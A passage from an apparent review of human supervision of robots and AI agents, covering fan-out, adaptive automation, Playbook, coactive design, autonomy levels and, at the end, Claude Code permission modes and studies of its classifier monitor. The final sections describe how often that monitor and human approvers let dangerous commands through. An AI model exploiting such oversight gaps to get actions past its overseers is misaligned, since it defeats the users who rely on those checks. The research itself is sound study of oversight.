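| 6 | 3.8 | 47 s | 3.0 | 92 s |
| 8 | 4.0 | 81 s | 3.0 | 150 s |

With 20-second interactions, four robots do the work of 3.2. Adding more robots brings the total closer to four but never past it, so the formula gives an upper limit rather than a sensible number to buy. Olsen and Wood also describe a plateau in task performance, and they add that surplus robots can lower performance if they still need attention. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results likewise suggest that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

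The calculation also treats the robots as independent, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly do in their work on human-robot teams. Trestle's robots depended on one another. If the mobile robot was waiting for help with a beam, the crane had to keep holding the connector and the Roving Eye had to stay in place, so one unanswered request could idle all three.

### Regaining the overview

An interaction takes longer when the operator has to find out what the robot was doing. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, regaining an understanding of its situation, working out a solution and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a small part of that time when there are several robots. The first two parts barely exist with a single robot, and both grow with the number of robots.

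Sellner and colleagues tested how to speed up the recovery. They interrupted 32 people playing a video game, showed them a recording of a robot trying to insert a beam, and asked which of seven errors had made it call for help. The recording was either a still image or a replay of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Participants saw the Roving Eye's video alone or with other camera views, a computer-generated diagram, or both.

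Participants answered fastest with replays of 5 to 10 seconds. They were faster than with the still image, even though they had to watch the replay to the end before answering. Adding camera views made them slower but more accurate, while adding the diagram did not significantly slow them. The journal article reports the best accuracy with 20 seconds of replay, whereas *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006) reports it with 10 seconds and three video feeds.

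Accuracy may matter more than these times suggest, because the researchers stopped the clock when a participant named the error, and an operator who misidentifies it will start the wrong repair. The participants were also new to the system, and experts might need less history.

Even a ten-second replay adds a lot to a short interaction. In the fan-out example, it lengthens the interaction from 20 seconds to 30 and lowers the maximum number of robots from four to three. With four robots and random requests, the average wait rises from 21 seconds to 43.

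Teams have nevertheless reached higher ratios of robots to operators. Two operators from Team Michigan controlled 14 robots at once in the 2010 Multi-Autonomous Ground-robotic International Challenge, according to *A Hands-Off, Multi-Robot Display for Communicating Situation Awareness to Operators* (Crossman, Marinier and Olsen, 2012). For one operator to control seven robots, the simple formula requires a neglect time at least six times the interaction time. Crossman and colleagues, who helped build the team's displays, partly credit a display that kept operators informed without requiring their input, which left their interaction time for giving the robots tasks.

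## Who adjusts the autonomy: adaptive automation and Playbook

An operator with several robots may need more automation just when they have the least time to arrange it. In *adaptive automation*, the machine decides when to change the division of work, for example by taking over a task when it detects that the operator is overloaded. The person makes that decision in *adaptable automation*. Friday was adaptive when its timer ran out and it took a decision back. Remote Agent's six levels were adaptable because the operators chose among them.

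Supporters of adaptive automation argue that overloaded people may not notice that they need help, or may be too busy to ask for it. Supporters of adaptable automation reply that people know about changes they make themselves, but lose track of what a machine is doing if it changes its role without being asked. For example, an operator who doesn't realise that a drone has stopped identifying targets may take an empty map to mean that there are no targets.

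Raja Parasuraman, one of the psychologists who had worked with Sheridan on the four stages of automation, ran experiments on both approaches.

### Deciding when to help

An adaptive system needs a trigger, and Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list several: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, predictions from a model of the operator, and combinations of these. An event trigger might switch on all of an aircraft's defences when a certain kind of attack begins. Such a trigger works only for events the designers foresaw, and it does not depend on how well the operator is coping.

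Measuring the operator's performance avoids that problem but introduces errors. Suppose help switches on if the operator misses at least three of the last four changes on a map. An operator who notices only 30 percent of changes would catch two or more of the four about 35 percent of the time, and so get no help. An operator who notices 60 percent would get help about 18 percent of the time. A longer record would reduce both errors, but help would arrive later.

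Parasuraman and his co-authors tested a performance trigger on 16 people, each of whom flew twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. The participants identified targets seen from a drone, restarted or rerouted a ground vehicle whenever it stopped, and acknowledged radio messages addressed to them. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which happened eight times per mission.

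In some missions, software took over target identification halfway through. In others, it did so only if the participant had scored below 50 percent on the first four icon changes. The remaining missions had no automation. The results for icon changes and questions come from the second half of each mission:

| | No automation | Help in every mission | Help below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
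| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between the two kinds of help was statistically significant on every measure except the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the better results with adaptive help to people getting it when they need it. But nearly everyone scored below the threshold, so the software stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same point as in the missions where everyone got it. Excluding the participants who had gone without help didn't change the results. Good timing therefore can't explain most of the gap, and it is unclear what does.

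A later experiment with simulated drones raises a similar doubt. A group whose level of automation changed with performance did about as well as a group whose level changed only with time.

The reconnaissance experiment also provides little evidence about whether shifts in automation surprise operators, because the software announced each shift by voice and text, made at most one per mission, and never handed the task back. However, a preliminary experiment with 16 people suggests that a machine can easily distract its operator. Participants noticed 35 percent of icon changes while working with the drone, but only 13 percent of those that coincided with a flashing request from the ground vehicle.

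### Adaptive against adaptable

In one experiment, 36 people learned to run a simulated, highly automated process plant and then operated it for four hours, partly in loud noise. Events triggered the shifts in automation for one group, the operator's performance triggered them for another, and the third group made the shifts themselves. No group clearly performed best. The people who controlled the shifts managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the shifts reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

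Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that operators may experience a performance trigger as a correction, or worry that the machine will take over when they falter. Her meta-analysis of 35 studies found that triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, produced the largest benefits, and performance triggers the smallest and least consistent. In one study she covers, Kaber and Endsley tested different levels of automation on a control task. The level largely determined how much work got done, but periods of adaptive automation improved performance on a second task, monitoring a display.

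Johnson estimates that, on average, variable automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5, compared with fixed automation or none. These averages don't settle the dispute, because they combine studies in which the machine changed the level of automation with studies in which the person did.

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared the two approaches with a combination of them. Each participant supervised 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. The robots found objects, and the participant decided which had come from a missing person's backpack. In the adaptive version, the robots chose where to search, and some began a closer search whenever the participant confirmed a find. In the adaptable version, which Hardin and Goodrich call adjustable autonomy, only the participant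 could change how the robots searched. In the mixed version, both the participant and the robots could make these changes.

Their second experiment, with 18 people and 72 trials, gave these results:

| | Robots decide | Person decides | Either decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most, about equal with mixed control | Most, about equal with person-only control |
| Time that robots sat idle | None | 18% | None |
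| Area searched | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Average time to classify an object, in simulator steps | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The idle robots support the main argument for adaptive automation. Some participants were too busy to give new orders, and others hadn't noticed that a group of robots had finished or couldn't find the group on the screen. But when the robots decided alone, they covered far more ground and still found fewer people, because they chose worse places to look. With mixed control, the participant could direct some robots to a promising area while the rest kept searching.

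This advantage depended on the setting. In a first experiment with 12 people, the three versions did not differ significantly in how many missing people the teams found. Hardin and Goodrich then slowed the robots and halved their chance of detecting an object, which made human judgement more valuable. They acknowledge that these changes made the simulation less realistic. The robots' trigger was a confirmed find, not a sign of overload, so the experiment is more about who should direct a search than about who should notice that an operator needs help.

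### Calling a play

If people are to make the shifts themselves, they need to be able to give instructions quickly. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman model these instructions on how a supervisor delegates to a human subordinate. Their design, Playbook, borrows from team sports, where a coach can call a play by name and the players know roughly what to do.

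A *play* in Playbook is a template for a task. It belongs to a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the person and the software share. For example, a surveillance play might include flying out, watching and returning, and flying out might include taking off and passing a series of waypoints. The person chooses a play and specifies as many of its details as she likes. According to Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a planner then checks whether the instructions are feasible and works out the remaining steps. During the mission, another program can make small adjustments to the plan.

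Suppose an operator wants drones to watch a bridge from 2 to 4 p.m. The bridge is 20 kilometres away, and each drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour and can stay in the air for 150 minutes. She could make the request at three levels of detail (the numbers are illustrative):

| What the operator specifies | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| "Watch the bridge from 2 to 4" | One drone would need 160 minutes, so it assigns two. They take off at 1:40 and 2:40 and watch for an hour each |
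| The same, but approaching over the lake, with drone 3 going first | It finds a 25-kilometre route over the lake, picks the second drone, and moves each take-off five minutes earlier |
| The same, but with every waypoint fixed along a 35-kilometre route, using only drone 3 | It reports that the mission would take 190 minutes and is impossible |

After the third request, the operator could allow a second drone and keep her route, since each drone would then need only 130 minutes. She could also fix the outward route and leave the return to the planner. The degree of automation can therefore differ between parts of one task.

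Miller distinguishes five things that a supervisor can specify: a goal, a plan, something to avoid, something to include, and the relative value of different outcomes. The subordinate must comply or report that it can't. Early Playbook prototypes let the operator specify plans and things to include, but not goals or things to avoid. An operator could call the task "watch the bridge" but could not give the planner the goal of finding out who was crossing it and let the planner choose the method.

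In a prototype mission planner for uncrewed combat aircraft, an operator who called an "airfield denial" play had to provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planner could fill in the rest of the plan, and the operator could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

### Capturing the flag

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two equal teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots and could direct them with plays, manually set waypoints, or both.

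In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface improved mission success and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did better with both plays and manual waypoint control than with either alone, though their workload rose slightly. This makes sense for a game with an opponent, because plays save time in familiar situations and waypoints let the person respond to moves that the plays don't cover.

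The third experiment compared eight interfaces that varied in how abstract an instruction could be and in whether a play could direct one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. One likely reason is that choosing how to give an instruction takes time, and an operator with eight robots has less time for each.

The RoboFlag results are good evidence for letting people choose among several ways to give orders. They don't show that people should control when work shifts between them and the automation, because Parasuraman and colleagues compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones, not with a system that made those shifts on its own.

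Later projects used plays with more realistic vehicles. *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) reports a preliminary usability evaluation of a delegation interface for one operator supervising several drones. The US Air Force Research Laboratory then led the development of IMPACT, a control station for defending a simulated military base with vehicles in the air, on the ground and on water. An operator could specify only a play's type and location, leaving the other settings to the software, or take more detailed control. These projects extended delegation to mixed groups of vehicles, but they didn't compare it with adaptive automation either.

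### When no play fits

Someone has to write a play before an operator can call it. In principle, operators could build new plays from existing ones or from scratch, but Miller acknowledges that his prototype didn't yet allow this. He also describes a difficulty with calling plays during a mission. If a drone is already circling when the operator asks it to watch the bridge, the software has to recognise that it can skip the take-off.

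An operator can handle some unusual situations by changing a play's details or switching to manual control, as in RoboFlag, but only if she is available. For situations that nobody can list in advance, Miller proposes that supervisors state how much they value different outcomes, so that the software can compare its options. An operator might assign 10 points to each hour of watching the bridge and −50 to the loss of a drone. If a storm then gives a drone a 25% chance of crashing during its last hour, staying is worth 10 − 0.25 × 50, or −2.5 points, and the drone should leave. Miller's group built such a system to divide communications capacity on a battlefield according to a commander's priorities. As with the planned KAoS component that could lift a ban, the result depends on numbers that are hard to choose.

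Delegation also takes attention. Directing a whole group with one play takes less attention than managing robots one at a time, which requires the operator to attend to each in turn. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues treat these as two different styles of management in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*. But the operator still has to notice when a new play is needed. Johnson suggests that the software could offer to step in and let the operator accept or refuse. This keeps the choice with the operator but adds a question to answer at a busy moment.

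Giving people more choice doesn't always help, either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about how it worked. Letting them choose how much information to see brought no further improvement over a fixed setting.

### Instructions in plain language

Miller requires the supervisor and the subordinate to share a language for delegation. In Playbook, "watch the bridge" refers to an entry in the task hierarchy, and the planner can't accept the request until it has the details that entry requires. The operator may still pick the wrong play, but there is no ambiguity about which one she picked.

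A language-model agent has no such entry for a request typed in plain language unless a developer adds one. "Keep an eye on the bridge this afternoon" could mean continuous video or a photograph every hour, and the end time is unclear. The agent can accept requests that nobody wrote a play for, but it may decide these details without the user knowing there was a choice.

A separate check can catch some of the resulting errors. A simulation like the one JPL's engineers used to check Perseverance's AI-planned drives can show that a route is unsafe, much as Playbook's planner can report that a drone would run out of power. The simulation can't detect that a safe route leads to the wrong rock, so a person who knows the intended destination still has to check the plan.

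## The case against levels of autonomy

Adaptive and adaptable automation differ in who moves control between a person and a machine. Jeffrey Bradshaw, who had helped to build KAoS, and several colleagues came to think that moving control was the wrong focus for design. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need to work together. Partners have to agree, usually without saying so, that they are working together and will warn each other before dropping out. Each must be able to predict and redirect the other's actions. They also need *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share about the work. The ten challenges describe what a machine would have to do to be this kind of partner.

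### Ice on the wing

Suppose ice builds up on one wing of an airliner, so that wing produces less lift. The autopilot corrects for the imbalance, a little at first and then harder. The aircraft stays level and the crew notices nothing. When the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew suddenly has to fly an aircraft that is already in trouble. Klein and colleagues call this a "bumpy transfer of control" and write that the general problem has contributed to several aviation incidents and accidents.

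The autopilot's level of automation stayed the same throughout, but its remaining margin was shrinking, and the crew had no way to see that. To work better with the crew, the autopilot would have to show how much of its margin it was using, so that they could predict when it would reach its limit. It would also have to get their attention and let them change what it was doing before it disengaged.

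Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, which Klein and colleagues expect to sound too early or too late. Suppose an autopilot can apply up to 20 degrees of correction and the alarm sounds at 16. If ice increases the correction needed by half a degree each minute, the crew has eight minutes to prepare, but if the increase is 8 degrees a minute, the crew has thirty seconds. A gust that briefly requires 17 degrees sets off the alarm unnecessarily. A display of the correction and how fast it is growing would be more informative in all three cases, but only if the crew looked at it.

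People often don't look at shared displays. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large one, and the brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure he had seen it, because the display gave the commander no way to tell. Such calls take time, and limiting the time and effort spent on coordination is another of the ten challenges.

Klein and colleagues also raise a problem for adaptive automation. The more a machine adapts to its operator, the harder it may be to predict, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt to it. They favour keeping agents under direction with changeable authority rules of the kind KAoS enforced. They report no experiment of their own, and their claims about what machines could do in 2004 are modest. They suggest that, at best, some future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does.

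### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested part of this argument with a computer game. A person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks that the team had to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, or any blocks outside the room they were in. The researchers made the agent as competent as they could. It remembered everything it had seen and carried out its tasks without mistakes.

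Twenty-four students played the game once at each of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Orders the person gives | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Short combinations, such as going to a room and entering it | Almost nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver one | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

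At every level, the agent reported only that it had finished a task. The researchers deliberately left out any other help with coordination, and predicted that the highest level of autonomy would not give the best results.

As autonomy rose, the students found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to follow. Both trends were statistically significant. At level 4, the two players wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the agent blocked the person's way into rooms far more often than at any other level. The teams lost ten blocks in the experiment, five of them at level 4. Fifteen of the students thought their team did best at level 3, and only four chose level 4. One student preferred level 3 because the agent was "automatic, but still have control".

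The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times improved with autonomy and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues add that 83 percent of the participants were not fastest at level 4. But if the four levels made no difference, we would expect about 75 percent, and a result of 83 percent or more would occur about one time in four. So the experiment shows that an uncommunicative agent with more autonomy caused more coordination errors, but not that it slowed the team down.

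Some measures of autonomy can be misleading. The agent spent far less time idle at the higher levels, but the amount of work done hardly changed. At level 4, a person could neglect the agent for the whole game. Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula therefore implies that one person could run any number of such agents, even though a single one was already getting in the way.

An obvious remedy would be to have the agent announce which colour it was about to fetch. None of the four versions did this, so the results don't show how many of the errors it would prevent.

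### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned their argument into a method for designing robots and their controls. They write that long experience with adjustable autonomy had taught them how hard it is to know what to adjust and when. A change in what one party does alters what the others need, often in ways that are hard to predict, and dividing a job into tasks and allocating them ignores this.

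The method starts from *capacity*, which is everything a party needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skill, energy and time. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds has a hard dependency when the crate is heavier, because it can't do the job without help. In a soft dependency, help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. *Interdependence* covers the relationships that the parties use to manage both kinds of dependency.

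Soft dependencies are hard to describe as transfers of control. When someone says that it has started to rain, no decision is transferred and nobody's level of autonomy changes. Johnson and colleagues think that good teams differ from great ones largely in how they handle soft dependencies, though they offer this as an observation rather than a measurement.

Help also creates new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around safely needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A designer who adds a helper to a system therefore has to check what the helper will need.

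For each relationship the designer decides to support, the method asks for three properties:

- *Observability*: the parties can see the relevant parts of each other's status, and of what each knows about the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: each party's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around them.
- *Directability*: each party can influence what the others do, by anything from a command to a warning.

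In *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), Christoffersen and Woods had already named two of these, observability and directability, as the basic requirements for an automated team member. Johnson and colleagues stress that the aim is to have enough of each property, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Picking up a hose

The designer fills in an *interdependence analysis table* to find out what a particular task requires. For each step, the designer lists the capacities needed and gives every party two colour ratings, one as the performer and one as a helper. A performer is green if it can do the step, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. For a helper, red means it can't help, orange that its help is required, yellow that it would make the step more reliable, and green that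 it might make the step more efficient.

The group used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task involved picking up a hose. A simplified table, with the robot as performer and the operator as helper, looks like this:

| Capacity needed | The robot | The operator's help | What the designers had to provide |
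|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Required, and easy to give | A view of the scene, and a way to show the robot where the hose is |
| Take steps without falling | Can | Almost useless, because of the network delay | A very reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | A preview of the arm's movement, and a way to change it |
| Check the grasp | Cannot | Required | A view from another angle, and a pause before the next action |

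No single level describes this task. The robot depends entirely on the operator to recognise the hose but balances without help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages would separate some of these steps, but the last row contains a requirement that wouldn't appear in either scheme. The robot's hand hides the hose from its camera, so an operator who must approve every grasp still can't tell whether the grasp is good.

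The designers therefore gave the operator a three-dimensional model of the scene, viewable from any side. The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy of it into place. When the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the copy moved away from the real hose, and the operator could correct this by dragging it back. This happened 34 times in the five hose runs. The operator could also drag a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach that position.

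Operators used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the rest. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed joint control.

### From a script to a shared script

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. On a scale of levels, this counted as more autonomy, but it failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then made the recorded script pause before each step and show the operator what it would do. The operator could see a mistake in advance but could only abort and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

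In the contest, the team used about ten scripts in each hose run, and half of them ran without intervention. Operators paused the scripts about nine times a run and corrected about seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

Twenty-six teams competed. Each had to complete five versions of each of three tasks (crossing rough ground, connecting the hose and driving a car), with 30 minutes per attempt and a network delay of at least half a second. DARPA rewarded teams that sent little data, to encourage autonomy, but Johnson's team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) accepted a penalty so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. Some rivals saved more time or data, but none completed as many tasks.

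A contest can't isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams also differed in skill, software and practice, and IHMC had a good walking program. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same controls without their method, but they credit the table with helping them decide what not to build. With nine months to prepare, they didn't spend time on software to recognise the hose, because a person could do that more reliably.

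### The person as a source of error

*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in all three phases of the competition, two of which used real robots. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) also links success in the last phase to balancing the operator's abilities with the robot's, though this is a correlation across teams with very different robots.

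The Finals also exposed a difficulty with keeping people closely involved. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' reports in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that all of the top six teams had made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. They conclude that interfaces should give the operator little information and few options. They suggest that an ideal interface might have a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

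That is hard to reconcile with IHMC's virtual arms, movable views and joint controls. Each extra option gives a tired operator another way to make a mistake, but the option IHMC used least saved three runs. Atkeson's own team had some success with a simpler form of help. Its software detected when the robot was about to push itself over and froze it, giving the operator time to step in. The robot didn't fall in the Finals.

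The same reports suggest that operators do want levels of a sort. Across the teams, they wanted to command single joints, hand movements, target grasps or whole tasks, and to switch between these quickly. The Robot Report, a trade news site, described IHMC's method at the Finals as a "sliding scale of autonomy". A set of levels can be a good way to present an operator's choices even if it is a poor guide for the engineer who has to decide what each level needs.

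### What levels can predict

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods explicitly criticized levels of autonomy in their 2013 paper *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The myths they list include the beliefs that autonomy is a single quantity and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning future systems.

David Kaber and Mica Endsley defended the idea of levels in a journal debate in 2018. Designers still have to decide how much a machine will do, and Endsley considered that choice a key part of the design because it affects people's workload and how well they understand the situation. Christopher Miller, who had developed Playbook, saw value in good schemes of levels but warned that dividing automation into a few steps discards information.

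The best support for the defenders came from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when machines went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. A designer can use a result like this before working out any details in an interdependence table.

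Suppose a higher level of automation gains 2 points for each hour of routine work but loses an extra 100 points at each failure, because the person has lost track of the situation. The higher level is worthwhile if the automation fails less than once in 50 hours. If a better display halves the loss, it is worthwhile if the automation fails less than once in 25 hours. The level matters, but its value depends on how well the person can see what the automation is doing, which most scales of automation hardly describe.

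Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies outside the laboratory. They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. Onnasch and her colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. The disagreement makes the meta-analysis a less certain guide for designers of complex plants, since trained crews with procedures and several displays may compensate for losses that a student at a single screen can't.

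### Five roles for the users of AI agents

Levels have returned with language-model agents. In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five, each named after the role that the user plays. For a calendar assistant, they might work like this:

| Level | User's role | Planning a busy week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the week and has the assistant make single changes |
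| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan, and either can take over part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant leads and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant works alone and stops only for consent or when it gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant works alone, and the user can watch and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities, so a very capable agent can run at level 1. They also propose certificates that would state how autonomously an agent may operate. A certificate needs a short label that people outside the project can understand, and an interdependence table would not provide one.

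The scheme answers one of the old objections because it describes what the person does as well as the machine. But a single role seldom fits a whole job, since users often want more say over some steps than others. Mirsky and colleagues find that in long tasks, people often state the result they want far more clearly than they state how authority over the steps is divided. Assigning one level to the entire task would leave that division just as vague.

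The approver has the same problem as the operator who couldn't see behind the robot's hand. Suppose the assistant asks to move a client meeting to Thursday and shows only the old and new times. The user can't see that the client has already agreed to two other changes this month. Mirsky and colleagues note that referring a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The user has level 4 authority, but her approval adds almost no protection.

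An observer also needs to keep up with the assistant. If it sends 40 messages in a minute and the user can read only six, turning it off at the end of that minute stops further messages but doesn't recall the 34 she hasn't read. To make the observer's role meaningful, a designer might have the assistant group its messages, hold them briefly before sending, or mark the ones it can't undo. Two level 5 assistants could differ in all of these respects.

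The five roles also don't specify what an agent owes to others when it can't finish. Klein and colleagues expected a partner to warn the team before dropping out. Mirsky and colleagues ask for something similar in software that coordinates several agents. It should record who is responsible for what and which commitments are still open, so that the agents reorganise the work after a failure instead of just calling the language model again. If the assistant has promised a client an answer by noon and loses access to the calendar at eleven, somebody has to tell the client, whether the user is an approver or an observer.

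## How language-model agents hand over control today

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. Its *permission modes* set what it may do without asking, and Anthropic's documentation describes six of them. The user can switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab, and can in this way go from observing the agent's work to approving its actions.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the date field on a booking website and to clean up the project's old branches. A branch is a separate version of the code in which somebody works on a change. Some branches exist only on her machine, while others are on a server she shares with colleagues, and deleting one of those could destroy a colleague's work. The agent's freedom to delete them depends on the mode:

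| Mode | How the agent works | The command to delete shared branches |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access | Waits for the developer's answer |
| Accept edits | Edits project files freely, but asks before most other commands | Waits for the developer's answer |
| Plan | Investigates and proposes changes without making them | Appears in the plan for her approval |
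| Auto | Has a second model review its riskier actions | Runs if the second model allows it |
| Don't ask | Does only what needs no approval or what a rule already allows | Fails unless a rule allows it |
| Bypass permissions | Skips almost all checks | Runs at once |

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

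### One job, step by step

The developer starts in plan mode, where Claude Code reads the code and writes a plan. She can edit the plan, send it back with comments or approve it. When she approves it, she also chooses whether to review each edit herself or switch to auto mode, so she decides what the agent will do and how closely to supervise it in the same step.

The agent may then ask the user which branches count as old. It is less likely to ask in auto mode, which Anthropic designed to nudge the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The user can interrupt at any time, for instance if the agent starts rewriting the wrong file.

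If the developer chose to review commands by hand, the agent stops and shows her the command that would delete the shared branches. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews the command. It should block the deletion because she never said which branches to delete. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer, such as listing the branches for her. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the developer gets the approval requests again.

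In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask, so it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the job. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier doesn't return a verdict. Friday did the opposite and acted if its user hadn't replied within five minutes. Refusing works well for deleting old branches, which do no harm if they stay another day, but it would have left Friday's users waiting in the meeting room.

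### How people use the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic launched auto mode, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced on 24 March.

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat.

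People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

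That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the agent's decisions may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The study also can't show how many uninterrupted turns contained a mistake the user should have stopped.

The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In many of those cases the agent presumably needed help but hadn't asked for it. Trestle's robots likewise couldn't ask for help with failures they didn't detect.

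Claude sorted these stops and interruptions into categories because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. Anthropic also says the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Claude rated individual actions by the customers' agents for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Nearly half the actions were software engineering, but one of the most autonomous groups was sending meeting reminders to participants, a task familiar to users of Electric Elves. It scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million.

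### Approving without looking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The two rates alone don't prove this, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user who rejects a plan may only want to change part of it.

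In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

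The published counts imply that requiring a tester's approval in addition to auto mode's check would have stopped only 6 more commands, and that 110 of the 1,053 would still have passed both checks.

The testers worked in a test environment, though, and had less to lose than a developer working on their own project. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

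Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm.

Careful manual review is not always the realistic alternative, either. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

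### The second model

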